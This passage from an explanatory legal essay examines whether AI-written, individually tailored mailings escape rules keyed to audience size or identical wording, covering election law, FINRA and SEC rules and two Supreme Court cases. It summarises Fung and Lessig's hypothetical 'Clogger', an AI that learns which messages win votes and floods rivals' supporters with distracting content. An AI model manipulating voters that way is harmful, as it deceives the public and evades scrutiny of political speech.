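# AI-tailored messages and the legal line between private letters and mass communication

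## Why the law treats a letter differently from a broadcast

Many laws treat a message to one person differently from a message to many. Rules on selling shares, election advertising, sales calls and false advertising all do this in some form, and most of them rest on the idea that anyone can tell the two apart. A firm that wants to reach 10,000 households ordinarily writes one letter and posts 10,000 copies, which nobody would mistake for private correspondence. Suppose the firm instead gives the same list to a language model, an AI system that writes text in response to instructions, along with a few facts about each household, and posts 10,000 letters of which no two share a paragraph. The sender, the households and the thing for sale are the same, and the only difference is that the wording now varies from letter to letter.

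Even a small sender can afford such a mailing. A candidate for Congress in Kentucky sent tens of thousands of individually written letters for a little under $50,000, according to Government Technology's *Congressional Candidate Uses AI to Write to Thousands*. Whether the law treats letters like these as one mass communication or as thousands of private ones depends on how each rule defines what it covers, and lawmakers have mostly used three kinds of definition.

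### Three kinds of test

The simplest way to distinguish a letter from a broadcast is to count the recipients. An *audience threshold* is a rule that imposes duties once a message reaches more than a set number of people. US broker rules, for example, put stricter duties on a written message once it goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days.

A *sameness test* adds the condition that messages must be identical or substantially similar to be counted together. In US election law, the Code of Federal Regulations entry *Mass mailing* defines the term as more than 500 pieces of mail or faxes "of an identical or substantially similar nature" within 30 days. Pieces that share substantially the same template still count as similar if they differ only in immaterial ways, such as the recipient's name, occupation or location.

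A *relationship test* depends on whether the sender and recipient already know each other. Ohio's conduct code for lawyers had such a test in 1970, and a footnote to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Assn* (1978) sets it out. A lawyer who told someone, unasked, to hire a lawyer could not then take the case unless the person was a close friend, a relative or a former client.

The firm's two mailings get the same result under the relationship test, because both go to strangers, however much the second letter says about their lives. Under the sameness test, the printed letters count together, but the individually written ones may well not. The audience threshold may also depend on whether the letters are the same. Each mailing has 10,000 recipients, but if the regulator has to count the recipients of "a message", and each household gets a message of its own, then each individually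 written letter has only one recipient.

### Tailoring and targeting

A sender can use personal information for targeting or for tailoring, which are easily confused. *Targeting* means choosing who receives a message. *Tailoring* means using information about a recipient to change what the message says to fit that person. A lawyer who sends the same printed letter to every homeowner facing foreclosure is targeting but not tailoring. A charity that writes to everyone in a town but mentions each person's job and street is tailoring with hardly any targeting.

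Psychologists call the tailoring of persuasive messages "personalized persuasion." In *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, Teeny and Matz (2026) define it as fitting a message's content to an individual's preferences, needs and motivations. Sellers did this long before AI, but slowly and at some expense. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), Teeny calls the change "the industrialization of influence" and says a sender can potentially fit a message to one person as closely as a salesperson with all the relevant information could. He also thought that AI was, for the time being, more useful for targeting advertisements than for tailoring messages.

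One example in that article shows why tailoring is difficult for a regulator even when nobody lies. A politician may have made hundreds of statements, and an AI tool could show each voter only the one that best matches the voter's values. An official who read any single message would find nothing wrong with it, and would have to compare many messages to see what the sender was doing.

Much political outreach falls between a letter and a broadcast. In *Personalized Voter Outreach Can Be the Difference Maker in ’26*, published in Campaigns & Elections, David Kloiber, who ran the Kentucky mailing and now sells tailoring software to election campaigns, describes the usual method as sorting voters into buckets and sending each bucket a version of the same message. Because he sells the alternative, he has an interest in making this method sound crude. But if his description is right, voters in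 the same bucket receive the same message, and someone who collected one letter from each bucket would have read the whole campaign. A campaign here means all the messages one sender sends for one purpose, whatever their wording.

### Reasons for drawing a line

A false promise in a private letter misleads one reader, but the same promise in 10,000 letters can mislead thousands. Many of them lose too little to be worth a lawsuit, so lawmakers have reason to step in earlier and ask more of the sender. This is probably the most basic argument for treating mass messages more strictly, and it applies even when each letter is worded differently, because the false promises do about as much damage.

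The work of checking messages, however, depends heavily on whether they share the same wording. An official can read one circular in a few minutes and know what everybody received, but private letters may all differ and have to be read separately. In a comment on its 1984 model conduct rules, quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Shapero v. Kentucky Bar Association* (1988), the American Bar Association, the national lawyers' body, said that state disciplinary agencies already struggled to investigate specific complaints. It added that staff who did read lawyers' letters would know too little about the recipient's problem to say whether a letter was misleading.

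People also expect officials to leave their letters alone. In the United States, this protection depends on the postage rate. First-Class Mail is closed against postal inspection, and federal law restricts anyone other than the addressee from opening it or reviewing its contents, according to the U.S. Postal Service's *Eligibility Requirements for Standard Mail* (2004). A sender who chooses the cheaper bulk marketing rate gives up that protection. Under the U.S. Postal Service's *243 Prices and Eligibility*, mailing at that rate counts as consent to inspection, even if the envelope is sealed.

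Third parties can also challenge a public claim more easily than a private one. When a claim appears in a newspaper, a competitor can dispute it, a reporter can investigate it, and a friend of the reader can say that it is nonsense. None of them will see a claim in a sealed letter unless the recipient shares it. This consideration conflicts with the others. Respect for privacy is a reason to leave one-to-one messages alone, but the lack of outside scrutiny is a reason to worry about them more, and some rules do impose heavier duties on private messages.

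### Two cases about lawyers looking for clients

In February 1974 an Ohio lawyer named Ohralik heard about a car accident, went to the hospital and offered to represent the injured driver, an 18-year-old in traction. He then visited her passenger, also 18, uninvited on the day she came home from the hospital. He carried a hidden tape recorder, told her he had a "little tip" about an insurance policy, and got her to say "O.K." to a fee of one third of any money she recovered. Both women later dismissed him and complained, and Ohio's highest court suspended him indefinitely.

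The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the punishment. Only a year earlier, in *Bates*, it had ruled that states could not impose a blanket ban on truthful advertising of routine legal services, so it was now treating the private approach more strictly than the public one. The Court reasoned that a reader is free to act on an advertisement or not, whereas a lawyer at the bedside may press for an immediate answer, leaving no time to compare or reflect. The listener hears one side, with "no opportunity for intervention or counter-education" by the bar or by people close to her. In-person solicitation is also "not visible or otherwise open to public scrutiny", since the only witnesses are often the two people involved. Because a state could hardly enforce the rule if it had to prove actual harm each time, the Court allowed states to discipline lawyers for soliciting in circumstances likely to cause harm,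 without showing that harm had followed.

Ohralik used an old form of tailoring when he visited the passenger at home. To persuade her, he drew on what he had learned from the driver's parents and on the fact that the driver had already agreed to hire him. But the Court's holding was narrow. It concerned a lawyer soliciting in person for money, and the opinion distinguished such conduct from political expression, which has much stronger constitutional protection. The reasoning therefore doesn't automatically apply to a candidate's letters.

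*Shapero* began in 1985, when a Kentucky lawyer asked the state's advertising commission to approve a letter to people facing foreclosure suits, which opened, "It has come to my attention that your home is being foreclosed on." The commission found nothing false in the letter but declined to approve it, because Kentucky let a lawyer send a written advertisement to an individual only if a whole class of people got it at about the same time and no specific event in the recipient's life had prompted it. This reversed the usual logic, since a lawyer's advertising letter was lawful only if it was a circular. Kentucky's highest court then replaced this rule with the Bar Association's model rule, which barred lawyers from soliciting strangers for gain, by letter as well as in person, but exempted circulars sent generally to people who might find the service useful.

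Six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state could not ban such letters outright when they were truthful. Kentucky's bar had called the case "*Ohralik* in writing". The majority answered that the mode of communication was decisive, because a letter has no coercive presence and its recipient can put it in a drawer to think about later or throw it away. The state could not object to the targeting either, since the First Amendment does not allow a ban on speech because it is more efficient. Kentucky could not have stopped the lawyer from mailing the general public an identical letter that opened with the question "Is your home being foreclosed on?", so it could not forbid him to send his letter only to those who needed it.

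The majority acknowledged that a letter that is "personalized (not merely targeted)" carries a greater risk of deception, because the recipient may overestimate how well the lawyer knows the case or think the trouble is worse than it is. Its remedy was to have the lawyer file the letter with a state agency, which could demand proof of any stated fact, ask how the lawyer had discovered it, or require a label identifying the letter as an advertisement. The majority saw no evidence that checking such letters would be appreciably more burdensome than checking ordinary advertisements.

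That finding was reasonable for a form letter, which an agency reads once. It seems less reasonable for 10,000 differently worded letters, each stating facts about a different person. A regulator might use software to read them, or read only a sample, but the Court had no reason in 1988 to ask whether either would be enough.

Justice O'Connor, dissenting with two colleagues, was already uneasy about tailored letters. She wrote that "personalized" form letters are designed to suggest that the sender knows and cares about the recipient. She thought this fairly transparent from someone selling consumer goods but more misleading from a lawyer, whose profession has a duty to put clients first. She also pointed to a check that the filing remedy could not replace. A lawyer who cares about his reputation among other lawyers will hold back in a newspaper advertisement because they will see it, but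 they rarely see his letters.

Some current practices fall between in-person solicitation and letters. NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* describes bots that sound like candidates and hold personalized text conversations with thousands of potential voters at once. A recipient can ignore a text, as she can a letter, and the exchange leaves a written record, which removes much of the difficulty of proof in *Ohralik*. But a bot that replies immediately can press her for an answer in a way that a letter can't.

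### Why the old tests worked

For a long time, a sender who wanted to reach many people with little work had to send them nearly the same words, because composing a letter takes much longer than copying one. Large audiences and identical texts therefore went together, and a rule could use either one as a sign of the other.

Postal officials relied on this distinction more than a century ago. In March 1889 the British Postmaster General told Parliament, according to its official record, Hansard, that circulars "in identical terms" to several people could be posted for a halfpenny, while a letter cost a penny. That August an MP asked him about printed notices that Irish loan funds sent to borrowers in default and that railway companies sent to customers about their goods. Hansard records his reply that both were letters, even though they were printed, because the particulars in them must vary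 from one recipient to the next.

Hansard (1904) records that firms were printing circulars to look like typewriting, and that the post office gave these the cheap rate only if the sender handed in at least twenty copies at once and drew attention to what they were. The New Zealand Gazette's *Postal Regulations* set the same minimum. A printed slip telling someone that his account was "very much overdue" was personal correspondence if it came alone, but could pass as a circular if twenty identical copies went out together. Both post offices used quantity to decide whether a piece of paper was private, which worked because the texts were the same.

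Mail merge first seriously challenged that assumption. From about 1980, word processors could fill the blanks in a fixed text from a list, so that each copy differed a little. Until then, according to the Federal Register (2004), American postal rules had treated any piece containing personal information as First-Class Mail. Advertisers now wanted to mention a customer's past purchases and still pay the bulk rate, and in the early 1980s the Postal Service gave them a limited exception. Its example was a candy firm that sent each customer a catalogue with a list of the gifts they had sent the year before, including the recipients' names and addresses, and asked whether they would like to send the same again. The firm kept the bulk rate because the list's only purpose was to sell more candy.

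The exception did not settle the matter for long, because mailers built fuller files on their customers and began to put personal details into warranties, tax materials and loan offers, only some of which were advertisements. When the Postal Service proposed a clearer rule in 2004, it received 402 comments, about 350 of them from nonprofit organizations and their representatives. The version it adopted allows personal information in bulk mail only if the sole reason for including it is to support the advertising or the appeal for money. Officials now had to judge why letters differed, which is harder to tell from an envelope's contents than whether they were the same.

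The older conditions still apply alongside it. A bulk mailing needs at least 200 pieces or 50 pounds of mail, and each printed piece must have the same contents as a piece sent to at least one other addressee, apart from the permitted personal information. The flow chart in the U.S. Postal Service's *USPS Marketing Mail Eligibility* includes the question of whether 200 or more pieces carry the same personal information. On a plain reading, the firm's 10,000 individually written letters fail the requirement for matching contents, though the firm could argue that every difference between them is personal information in support of a sale. If it lost that argument, it would pay the First-Class price and its advertising would be closed to inspection.

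Mail merge made mass letters less uniform, but they still share a common text because the program only fills in blanks. Anyone with two copies can find that text, and the election rule's 2002 wording about templates fits such letters well. A language model can write letters without a fixed text. The sender supplies instructions and a list, and two of the resulting letters may have little in common beyond the signature and what is being sold.

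## Four views on what AI tailoring does to these rules

People disagree about how much this change matters. Some legal scholars and consumer advocates think rules that count recipients or compare texts have stopped working. US securities regulators believe their rules already cover tailored mailings. Some political scientists have found little sign that tailoring changes minds, which suggests the law should target something else. Free-speech groups and political consultants worry more about how lawmakers might respond. Few of these people have written specifically about audience thresholds or sameness tests. They have mostly argued about AI in elections, shopping or finance, so applying their arguments to these rules requires inference, sometimes a lot of it.

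### A mass audience without a mass message

In the 2023 Scientific American article *How AI Could Take Over Elections*, the political scientist Archon Fung and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig imagined a machine called Clogger, whose only objective is to make its client win an election. A language model would write texts, emails and social media posts for each voter. Clogger would learn which messages changed votes by trial and error, or reinforcement learning, and adjust what it sent each person based on their replies. It might also send the other candidate's likely supporters nonpolitical messages, such as items about sport or entertainment, to bury the political messages they were getting.

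Fung and Lessig don't discuss the numerical thresholds in any particular rule, but under the federal sameness test, Clogger could send millions of letters without sending enough similar ones to count as a mass mailing. An official who read one of its messages about football would see no electioneering in it. Fung and Lessig also doubt that candidates would hold back voluntarily, since a candidate whose opponent had such a machine would find it hard to go without one. Their remedies include tighter limits on personal data and a disclaimer telling voters that a machine wrote the message, and perhaps why they received it.

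Lauren Willis, a law professor at Loyola Law School, sees a similar weakness in the law on false advertising. American courts ask whether a statement would have misled a reasonable consumer, which is manageable when everyone saw the same television advertisement. Willis told Bloomberg Law's *AI, E-Commerce Test Limits of the Reasonable Consumer Standard* (2026) that sellers can now divide consumers so finely that "you would be deceiving all these little groups in slightly different ways". Someone who sued over 10,000 individually worded letters might have to show what each letter, or at least each sort of letter, led its reader to believe. In *Deception by Design*, Willis discusses the barriers to proving deception online under the heading "digital deception immunity".

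In *Algorithmic Personalization Features and Democratic Values*, Bassan argues that social media feeds can show each audience partial or even contradictory messages while leaving out the users who might correct them. Other people could usually find those posts if they looked, but a letter written for one household exists nowhere else, so it would exclude possible critics more completely.

In *The Persuasion Pipeline*, a report for the advocacy group Center for Digital Democracy, Kopp (2026) argues that existing rules assume "discrete, recognizable advertisements". AI systems instead tailor advertising to each person, choosing the kind of appeal as well as the product, so that one teenager is told that stock is running low and another that everybody is buying. A system may base that choice on a guess it makes during the conversation and then discards, which leaves an investigator little to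 examine. Kopp writes about marketing to children in California, and she accepts that current law covers parts of the system.

This is a strong argument against any rule that depends on similar wording, and a weaker one against other rules. Clogger was also a thought experiment. The Kentucky mailing, as its makers describe it, used tailored text but did not involve learning which letters won votes or conversing with recipients.

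### Regulators who think their rules already apply

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) addressed a version of this problem in 2020, about two years before ChatGPT appeared. Its marketing rule for investment advisers covers communications to more than one person but not most one-to-one messages. In the release explaining the rule, the SEC observed that technology let advisers send many people what looked like a personal message. It reasoned that the rule covers bulk emails and "algorithm-based messages" because advisers distribute them widely, even though each may be addressed to one person. An adviser also cannot avoid the rule by adding an investor's name to a template or by inserting the same table of results into otherwise different letters.

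How far this goes is less clear. In both the template and the table, the adviser repeats text or figures, and according to a footnote, some similarity between one-to-one messages does not bring them under the rule. An adviser whose 10,000 letters shared a purpose but no text could cite the footnote, and the SEC could cite its words about algorithms. Both passages are in the explanatory release, while the rule itself refers only to more than one person. Commenting on the new rule in general, SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce (2020) warned that advisers might end up learning their duties as much from staff interpretations as from the regulation. Tailored messages look like a case where that could happen.

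Brokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members. FINRA's *GenAI* says those rules are technologically neutral and apply to generative AI as they apply to "any other technology or tool". The brokers' threshold of 25 retail investors in 30 days separates *correspondence* from *retail communications*. FINRA says a chatbot's messages may be either, depending on the "nature and number of persons" who receive them.

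According to Bloomberg Tax's *FINRA Reminds Financial Firms How AI Use Poses Significant Risks*, a chatbot's exchange with one investor is probably correspondence, but standard replies sent to more than 25 investors a month are probably retail communications. Since that distinction depends largely on whether the replies are standard, a chatbot that worded its replies differently for each investor might produce only correspondence, however many investors it talked to.

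Correspondence must still be fair, balanced and not misleading, so tailoring a message does not permit a broker to lie. But it may let the broker avoid the requirement that a principal, meaning a qualified supervisor, approve the message before anyone sends it. In *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), the regulator FINRA acknowledged that this requirement is hard to apply to AI-written retail communications, partly because of their speed and volume. It proposed letting firms decide, based on risk, which retail communications need prior approval, and took comments until September 2026. The risk factors it listed include whether a message "appears to be tailored to a specific audience or individual". Tailoring may reduce supervision under the present threshold, but under the proposal it would be a reason for closer supervision.

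Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, defends existing law more broadly. He argues that people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then regulate it, and that the resulting statutes are brittle and tend to favour the big companies that help shape them. He adds that legislators can't learn enough about a fast-moving technology to write good rules for it. He would rely on general law about injuries, contracts and crimes, and let judges extend it case by case.

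This works fairly well for fraud, because a lie in a private letter can still be fraud. It works less well for audience thresholds, which are much closer to the specific, technical rules that Dickinson distrusts. A judge can develop the law of fraud but can't easily read "identical or substantially similar" to mean "sent for the same purpose". A lawsuit also needs a plaintiff who has noticed the harm and lost enough to sue.

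### Doubts about persuasion

Political scientists often find that election campaigns have very small effects. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) draws on 49 field experiments and concludes that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections is zero. *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) finds that messages a language model tailored to individuals were, overall, not detectably more persuasive than its untailored messages.

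If results like these hold outside experiments, a million different letters sway voters about as much as a million identical ones, and lawmakers who focus on the differences are regulating the wrong thing. They might do better to target deception, since a false claim does harm whether or not it is tailored to the reader. They might also limit the number of messages. Chiacchiaro warns in *Generative AI and Electoral Communications* that the increase in messages could overwhelm voters. Or they might regulate AI conversations, in which the machine can answer each objection as the voter raises it.

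The Kentucky mailing offers a small illustration, though two voters prove very little. Diane Arnson Svarlien, who translates Euripides, got a letter praising her translations and the book giveaway she runs. According to Government Technology, she recognised at once that AI had helped to write it and was "kind of tickled", but she told the reporter that it made her no more or less likely to support the candidate, David Kloiber. Another letter thanked Mike McKinley's wife for her service as a nurse. McKinley replied on Facebook that she had never been one, and that he would support a rival who actually knew him.

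Marketing scholars are more impressed by tailoring. *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* reviews research that supports its effectiveness, although co-author Jacob Teeny told Kellogg Insight that a fully personalised online world had not yet arrived. Even tiny effects might be useful to a campaign. Fung and Lessig's strongest version of a disclaimer would tell the voter that Clogger predicts the message will raise her chance of supporting its client by 0.0002%. Across 100 million voters, that is about 200 extra votes, which would rarely decide a national election, but Clogger would send each voter more than one message.

 

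Persuasion is only one reason for the thresholds, though. Another is that outsiders can rarely correct a lie in a private letter. Findings about general elections also may not apply to investments or insurance, because many voters have settled party loyalties, while many buyers have no fixed view of what they are being offered.

### Free speech and small campaigns

Regulators have already tried to apply mass-communication duties to individual messages, and the affected firms objected strongly. The SEC's first draft of its marketing rule covered communications to "one or more" persons. Commenters said advisers would have to review every message to see whether it was an advertisement, which would delay information investors needed and discourage ordinary exchanges with them. In response, the SEC excluded most one-to-one messages.

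The objection carries more weight for political speech, which has stronger protection. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, proposed that political advertisements disclose AI-generated content. The Institute for Free Speech, a nonprofit that defends First Amendment rights, opposed the plan in its *Comments on Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024). The FCC's draft covered images, audio or video "generated using computational technology", which, taken literally, includes almost every modern advertisement. If the FCC meant something narrower, speakers would have to guess what, and the Institute argued that such guesswork deters people from speaking. For example, a candidate who used a photo filter to hide grey hairs could not tell whether her advertisement needed a label.

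Those comments were about broadcast advertisements, which are not private. But the same problem of definition would arise, and might be worse, if a law counted individual letters as parts of a campaign. A volunteer who uses a chatbot to help her write to 30 neighbours is doing what Kloiber did on a smaller scale, and she would need to know whether the law covered her before she sent the letters.

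The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) represents people who run election campaigns for a living, so it has a commercial interest in light rules. In July 2025, it adopted principles asking lawmakers to exempt political texts from laws meant for commercial spam and to reject any cap on mass texting beyond the limits that phone carriers impose. It wants senders to be allowed to put the "paid for by" disclaimer on a linked page, because a long one leaves little room in a text. It also argues that separate state do-not-call registries are hardest on small campaigns, which struggle with the complexity. AAPC's *October 17, 2024 Advocacy News* (2024) warned that labels on AI-generated texts could put voters off before they reached the message. These demands go well beyond leaving private letters alone, since the AAPC wants lighter duties even for texts openly sent in bulk.

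Concern for small campaigns also comes from outside the industry. Chiacchiaro points out that AI lets a poorly funded candidate produce different material for different audiences, as a well-funded incumbent can. One congressional candidate in Pennsylvania used an AI caller that could converse in more than 20 languages. Kloiber put the energy cost of generating his letters at about $500, not counting labour. He and his partner did not check every letter, and a legal duty to do so would have raised the cost considerably, since reading 20,000 letters at a minute each takes more than 330 hours. Chiacchiaro still recommends that campaigns disclose their use of AI, so someone can value the help it gives small campaigns without accepting the AAPC's conclusions.

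Lawmakers have so far concentrated on imitations of real people. According to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), more than 30 states had laws on AI-generated media in political advertising by June 2026, most commonly requiring labels on deepfakes, which are realistic imitations of someone's voice or likeness. Kloiber considered telling readers that AI had helped write his letters but decided against it. Government Technology reports that he probably broke no state rule, because the few that exist cover manipulated audio and video.

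### What would change their minds

Four questions separate these views. The first is the legal question of whether each rule's wording covers messages that share a sender and a purpose but no text. A ruling that 10,000 differently worded letters count as one communication would address much of what Fung and Lessig fear, at least under that rule. The opposite ruling would hurt the SEC and FINRA most, because their confidence depends on reading the existing wording broadly, though Dickinson could still rely on fraud law. The Institute for Free Speech and the AAPC would have reason to fight a broad reading in court and could accept a narrow one. Neither ruling would give political scientists evidence about persuasion, but a broad one would make it more important to know whether the extra duties were worth the burden.

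The most useful experiments on whether tailoring persuades people would compare a tailored message with a good untailored one and then measure real votes or purchases. If tailoring had a large and lasting advantage, the sceptics would have to change position and Fung and Lessig's warning would become more urgent. If it had none, Clogger would be much less threatening and FINRA would have less reason to list tailoring as a risk factor, but Willis could still object that deception is hard to prove when it comes in many versions. The result would matter less to the speech groups, because the Supreme Court held in *Shapero* that a state can't ban speech for being efficient, but evidence that tailoring misled people, rather than just persuaded them, would weaken their case.

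It also matters whether anyone can check private messages for false statements. McKinley caught the mistake about his wife because he knows her. He might well have missed a false statement about a bill or a bond, and nobody else had his letter. If senders kept copies and software could reliably pick out the false ones, regulators could supervise tailored mail much as they supervise circulars, and much of the case that the thresholds have failed would disappear. If checking were also cheap, it would answer the complaint about costs to small campaigns, though not the objection to officials reading political mail. If checking didn't work, regulators would struggle, and so would anyone who wants rules aimed at deception, because an agency has to find false statements before it can punish them.

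A rule could instead count everyone a campaign reaches, or depend on whether the sender used automation or personal data. If it covered Kloiber's mailing but not the volunteer's 30 letters, it would give critics of the thresholds a practical reform and remove the speech groups' best argument about vagueness. Regulators might prefer such a rule to broadening their current definitions. People who doubt that tailoring persuades would probably accept a limit on total volume more readily than one based on personal data. If every alternative proved easy to evade or broad enough to cover ordinary letters, Dickinson's advice to do less would look better.

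## When a broker's or adviser's message counts as advertising

In the United States, a broker buys and sells securities for clients, while an investment adviser charges for advice about them. Many firms do both, so the same employee may write to the same client in either role. FINRA's rule for brokers depends mainly on how many people a message reaches in a month. The SEC's rule for advisers covers most marketing messages sent to more than one person, a much lower threshold. Neither rule includes a test for how similar messages must be to count together, so it is unclear how the rules apply when a firm sends a different message to each of thousands of people.

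### FINRA's three categories

FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* governs what brokers write to investors. Messages that go only to institutional investors, such as banks, government bodies and large retirement plans, fall into a separate category called *institutional communications*. Everyone else is a retail investor, whether or not they have an account with the firm. A written message to 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days is correspondence, and one to more than 25 is a retail communication. The 30 days can start at any time, so a firm that sends a letter to 20 retail investors on the first of the month and the same letter to 20 others on the fifteenth has sent a retail communication.

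The count includes existing customers. FINRA's *SEC Approves New Rules Governing Communications With the Public* explains that under the older rules, correspondence meant letters to any number of existing customers but fewer than 25 prospective ones. A supervising principal still had to approve some promotional letters to 25 or more existing customers. FINRA dropped the distinction between existing and prospective customers in February 2013, so a broker who now writes to 26 longtime clients to recommend a fund has sent a retail communication.

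### What changes above 25 recipients

A firm must have written procedures for reviewing correspondence, but nobody has to read every letter before it goes out. If the firm doesn't review everything in advance, FINRA expects it to train its staff, document the training and check that staff follow the procedures. If a message will go to enough people to count as a retail communication, a principal must approve it before the firm uses it or files it with FINRA, whichever comes first. Posts in online interactive forums are exempt from advance approval, as are messages that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products or services. For example, a notice that account statements are now online needs no advance approval, however many people receive it.

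Filing means sending the message to FINRA's Advertising Regulation Department, where staff check it against the rule. Firms have to file only some retail communications. If one promotes a particular mutual fund, the firm usually has 10 business days after first use to file it. Firms must file a few other kinds at least 10 business days before first use. In its first year, a new firm must do the same with anything it publishes on open websites, in newspapers or in other public media. Firms don't have to file correspondence routinely, but FINRA can ask to see any of a firm's written communications in a spot check.

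Firms must keep records of both kinds of message. For a retail communication, the records must also show when the firm first and last used it, which principal approved it and where any table or chart came from.

Most of the standards on content apply regardless of audience. Every message must be fair and balanced and give a sound basis for judging the investment. Brokers may not make false, exaggerated or promissory claims, or leave out a material fact if the omission would mislead. A broker who emails one client that a fund can't lose money breaks the rule, as he would if he put the claim on a billboard. Some other requirements also cover both correspondence and retail communications, such as naming the firm, disclosing a mutual fund's fees alongside its performance, and putting warnings next to customer testimonials about investment performance.

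The threshold affects who checks a message, and when, much more than what the message may say, because only a few content standards apply solely above it. A retail communication that compares investments must disclose all material differences between them, such as cost, safety and tax treatment. One that recommends a security must generally disclose certain conflicts of interest, such as the writer's ownership of the security.

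### One mailing of 5,000 letters

Suppose a broker wants to sell a mutual fund to 5,000 of its clients. It gives a language model the fund's documents, each client's age and holdings, and a page of instructions, and the model writes a letter to each client. In a widow's letter, it writes that the fund could steady her income. In a 30-year-old engineer's letter, it writes that he owns too much of his employer's stock and compares the stock with the fund. The broker sends the letters over two weeks. Each letter quotes the fund's past returns, so each ends with the same required figures on performance and fees. No two letters have any other paragraph in common.

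The firm could treat the mailing as 5,000 pieces of correspondence with one recipient each, while FINRA could treat it as one retail communication with 5,000 recipients. The firm's duties depend on which classification applies.

| Duty | 5,000 pieces of correspondence | One retail communication |
|---|---|---|
| Review before sending | The firm follows its own procedures and may read only some letters | A principal must approve the communication |
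| Filing with FINRA | None, unless FINRA asks | Within 10 business days of first use |
| Comparing the fund with other investments | General standards of fairness apply | The firm must also disclose all material differences |
| Records | The firm keeps the letters | The firm also records dates of use and the principal's approval |
| False or misleading claims | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The retail reading is hard to apply in practice because the mailing has no single text for a principal to approve. Reading all the letters at five minutes each would take more than 400 hours. A principal might instead approve the instructions and read a sample, but would then be approving most of the letters without knowing what the model had written.

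Filing raises the same difficulty. A firm doesn't have to refile a communication that it reuses without material change, and FINRA's examples of immaterial changes include a different colour scheme, a layout for phones and a fund's new name. A separate exclusion for templates covers only updated statistics and a few kinds of factual narrative, such as a description of recent market events. It doesn't cover advice that an engineer owns too much of one stock. If the mailing is a retail communication, the firm may therefore have to file every letter, or at least every version that differs materially.

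The wording of the rule favours the firm. The threshold depends on how many retail investors receive "any written (including electronic) communication", and each of these letters goes to one client. The definition has no provision for combining letters that share a sender and purpose. Elsewhere, the rule bars a firm from treating a communication as institutional if the firm has reason to believe that "any excerpt thereof" will reach a retail investor. The 25-person count has no similar wording, which makes it harder to argue that the shared fee figures turn 5,000 letters into one communication. The filing guidance also helps the firm somewhat, because if a materially different letter is a new item for filing, it is odd to treat it as the same item for counting.

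The rule's history and purpose support the retail reading. Before 2013, the rules classed form letters and telemarketing scripts as sales literature, which FINRA then generally moved into the new retail category. A sales script is still a retail communication if the firm uses it with more than 25 retail investors in 30 days, even though each investor hears it in a separate conversation. FINRA could compare the broker's page of instructions to such a script. The comparison is good if the instructions list the claims that every letter must make. It is weaker if the model chooses the claims, because clients might then receive quite different pitches, while those who hear a script all hear roughly the same one.

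The correspondence reading fits the text better when the letters really differ. Relying on it for a mailing would still be risky, because FINRA could cite the guidance about scripts, and the separate duties for personal recommendations might apply under either reading.

### FINRA's answer on chatbots

FINRA said in an answer published on 10 May 2024 that the category of a chatbot's message depends on the nature and number of its recipients. The number must be what separates correspondence from retail communications, since the nature of the recipients separates institutional from retail investors. But FINRA didn't say whether to count the people who received a particular reply or everyone who used the chatbot that month.

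If a firm counts each differently worded reply separately, almost everything its chatbot writes could be correspondence. Counting all users together would put most chatbots over the threshold within a day. A principal would then have to approve promotional replies before the chatbot sent them, unless an exception applied, which would make a live conversation impossible. This is a good reason to doubt that FINRA meant firms to count all of a chatbot's users together. The argument is weaker for letters, which can wait for approval.

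On either view, the firm must supervise the chatbot and keep the messages. FINRA's *Communications with the Public*, part of its 2026 report on overseeing firms, lists both among effective practices for AI. FINRA also reports that some firms reviewed electronic messages without adequate samples or targeted keyword searches. Sampling and keyword searches work best when messages are similar. A search for "guaranteed" won't find a promise that a language model has worded differently. Sampling also tends to miss rare errors. If ten of the 5,000 letters contained a false claim, a reviewer who read 100 at random would miss all ten about four times out of five.

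### More than one person

In *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021), the Federal Register release explaining its marketing rule for advisers, the SEC rejected a threshold like FINRA's. Commenters had asked it to exempt messages to as many as 10 or 25 people, partly so that firms in both businesses could follow one standard. The SEC reasoned that advisers might keep their mailings just below the limit and that typical marketing can go to a small group. A letter to 20 people that is correspondence when a broker sends it may therefore be an advertisement when an adviser does.

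Most messages to one person remain outside the rule. The SEC first excluded them in 1961, when it worried that a broad definition of advertising could cover even a face-to-face conversation between an adviser and a prospective client. A married couple who live together count as one person, and so do several employees of an institution that is thinking of hiring the adviser.

The rule's main definition is also limited to messages that offer securities advisory services to prospective clients, or new securities advisory services to existing ones. An adviser who tells 5,000 clients how their own accounts performed has not sent an advertisement, even if the letters are nearly identical. If the letters offered those clients a new service, the adviser would have to determine whether each was really one-on-one.

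The SEC describes messages that "appear to be personalized to single investors" but that advisers in fact send widely. It considers bulk emails and algorithm-based messages only "nominally directed at" one person. A template is still a mass mailing if the adviser adds a name and "other basic information about the investor." A table of returns that appears in many letters is an advertisement, but the SEC doesn't say that the rest of each letter becomes one.

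This language easily covers mail merge. It fits the language model's letters less well, because "appear" and "nominally" imply that the personalization is superficial. A letter about one client's holdings and retirement plans is personal in substance, and nobody else receives it. The SEC could reply that it named algorithm-based messages without an exception for well-tailored ones, and that an adviser who sends 5,000 of them is marketing widely by any ordinary standard. The SEC also told advisers to consider adopting procedures for spotting messages that only look one-on-one. It has a better basis than FINRA for covering such a mailing, though much of that basis lies outside the rule itself.

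Whether a message counts as advertising matters less for advisers than for brokers, because the SEC abandoned its plan to make advisers review and approve advertisements before use. An adviser's advertisement must still comply with seven general prohibitions, including bans on untrue statements and on material claims that the adviser can't substantiate. It must also follow detailed rules on performance. For example, an adviser who shows returns before fees must also show them after fees. General anti-fraud law applies to one-on-one messages whether or not they count as advertising.

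### Projected returns

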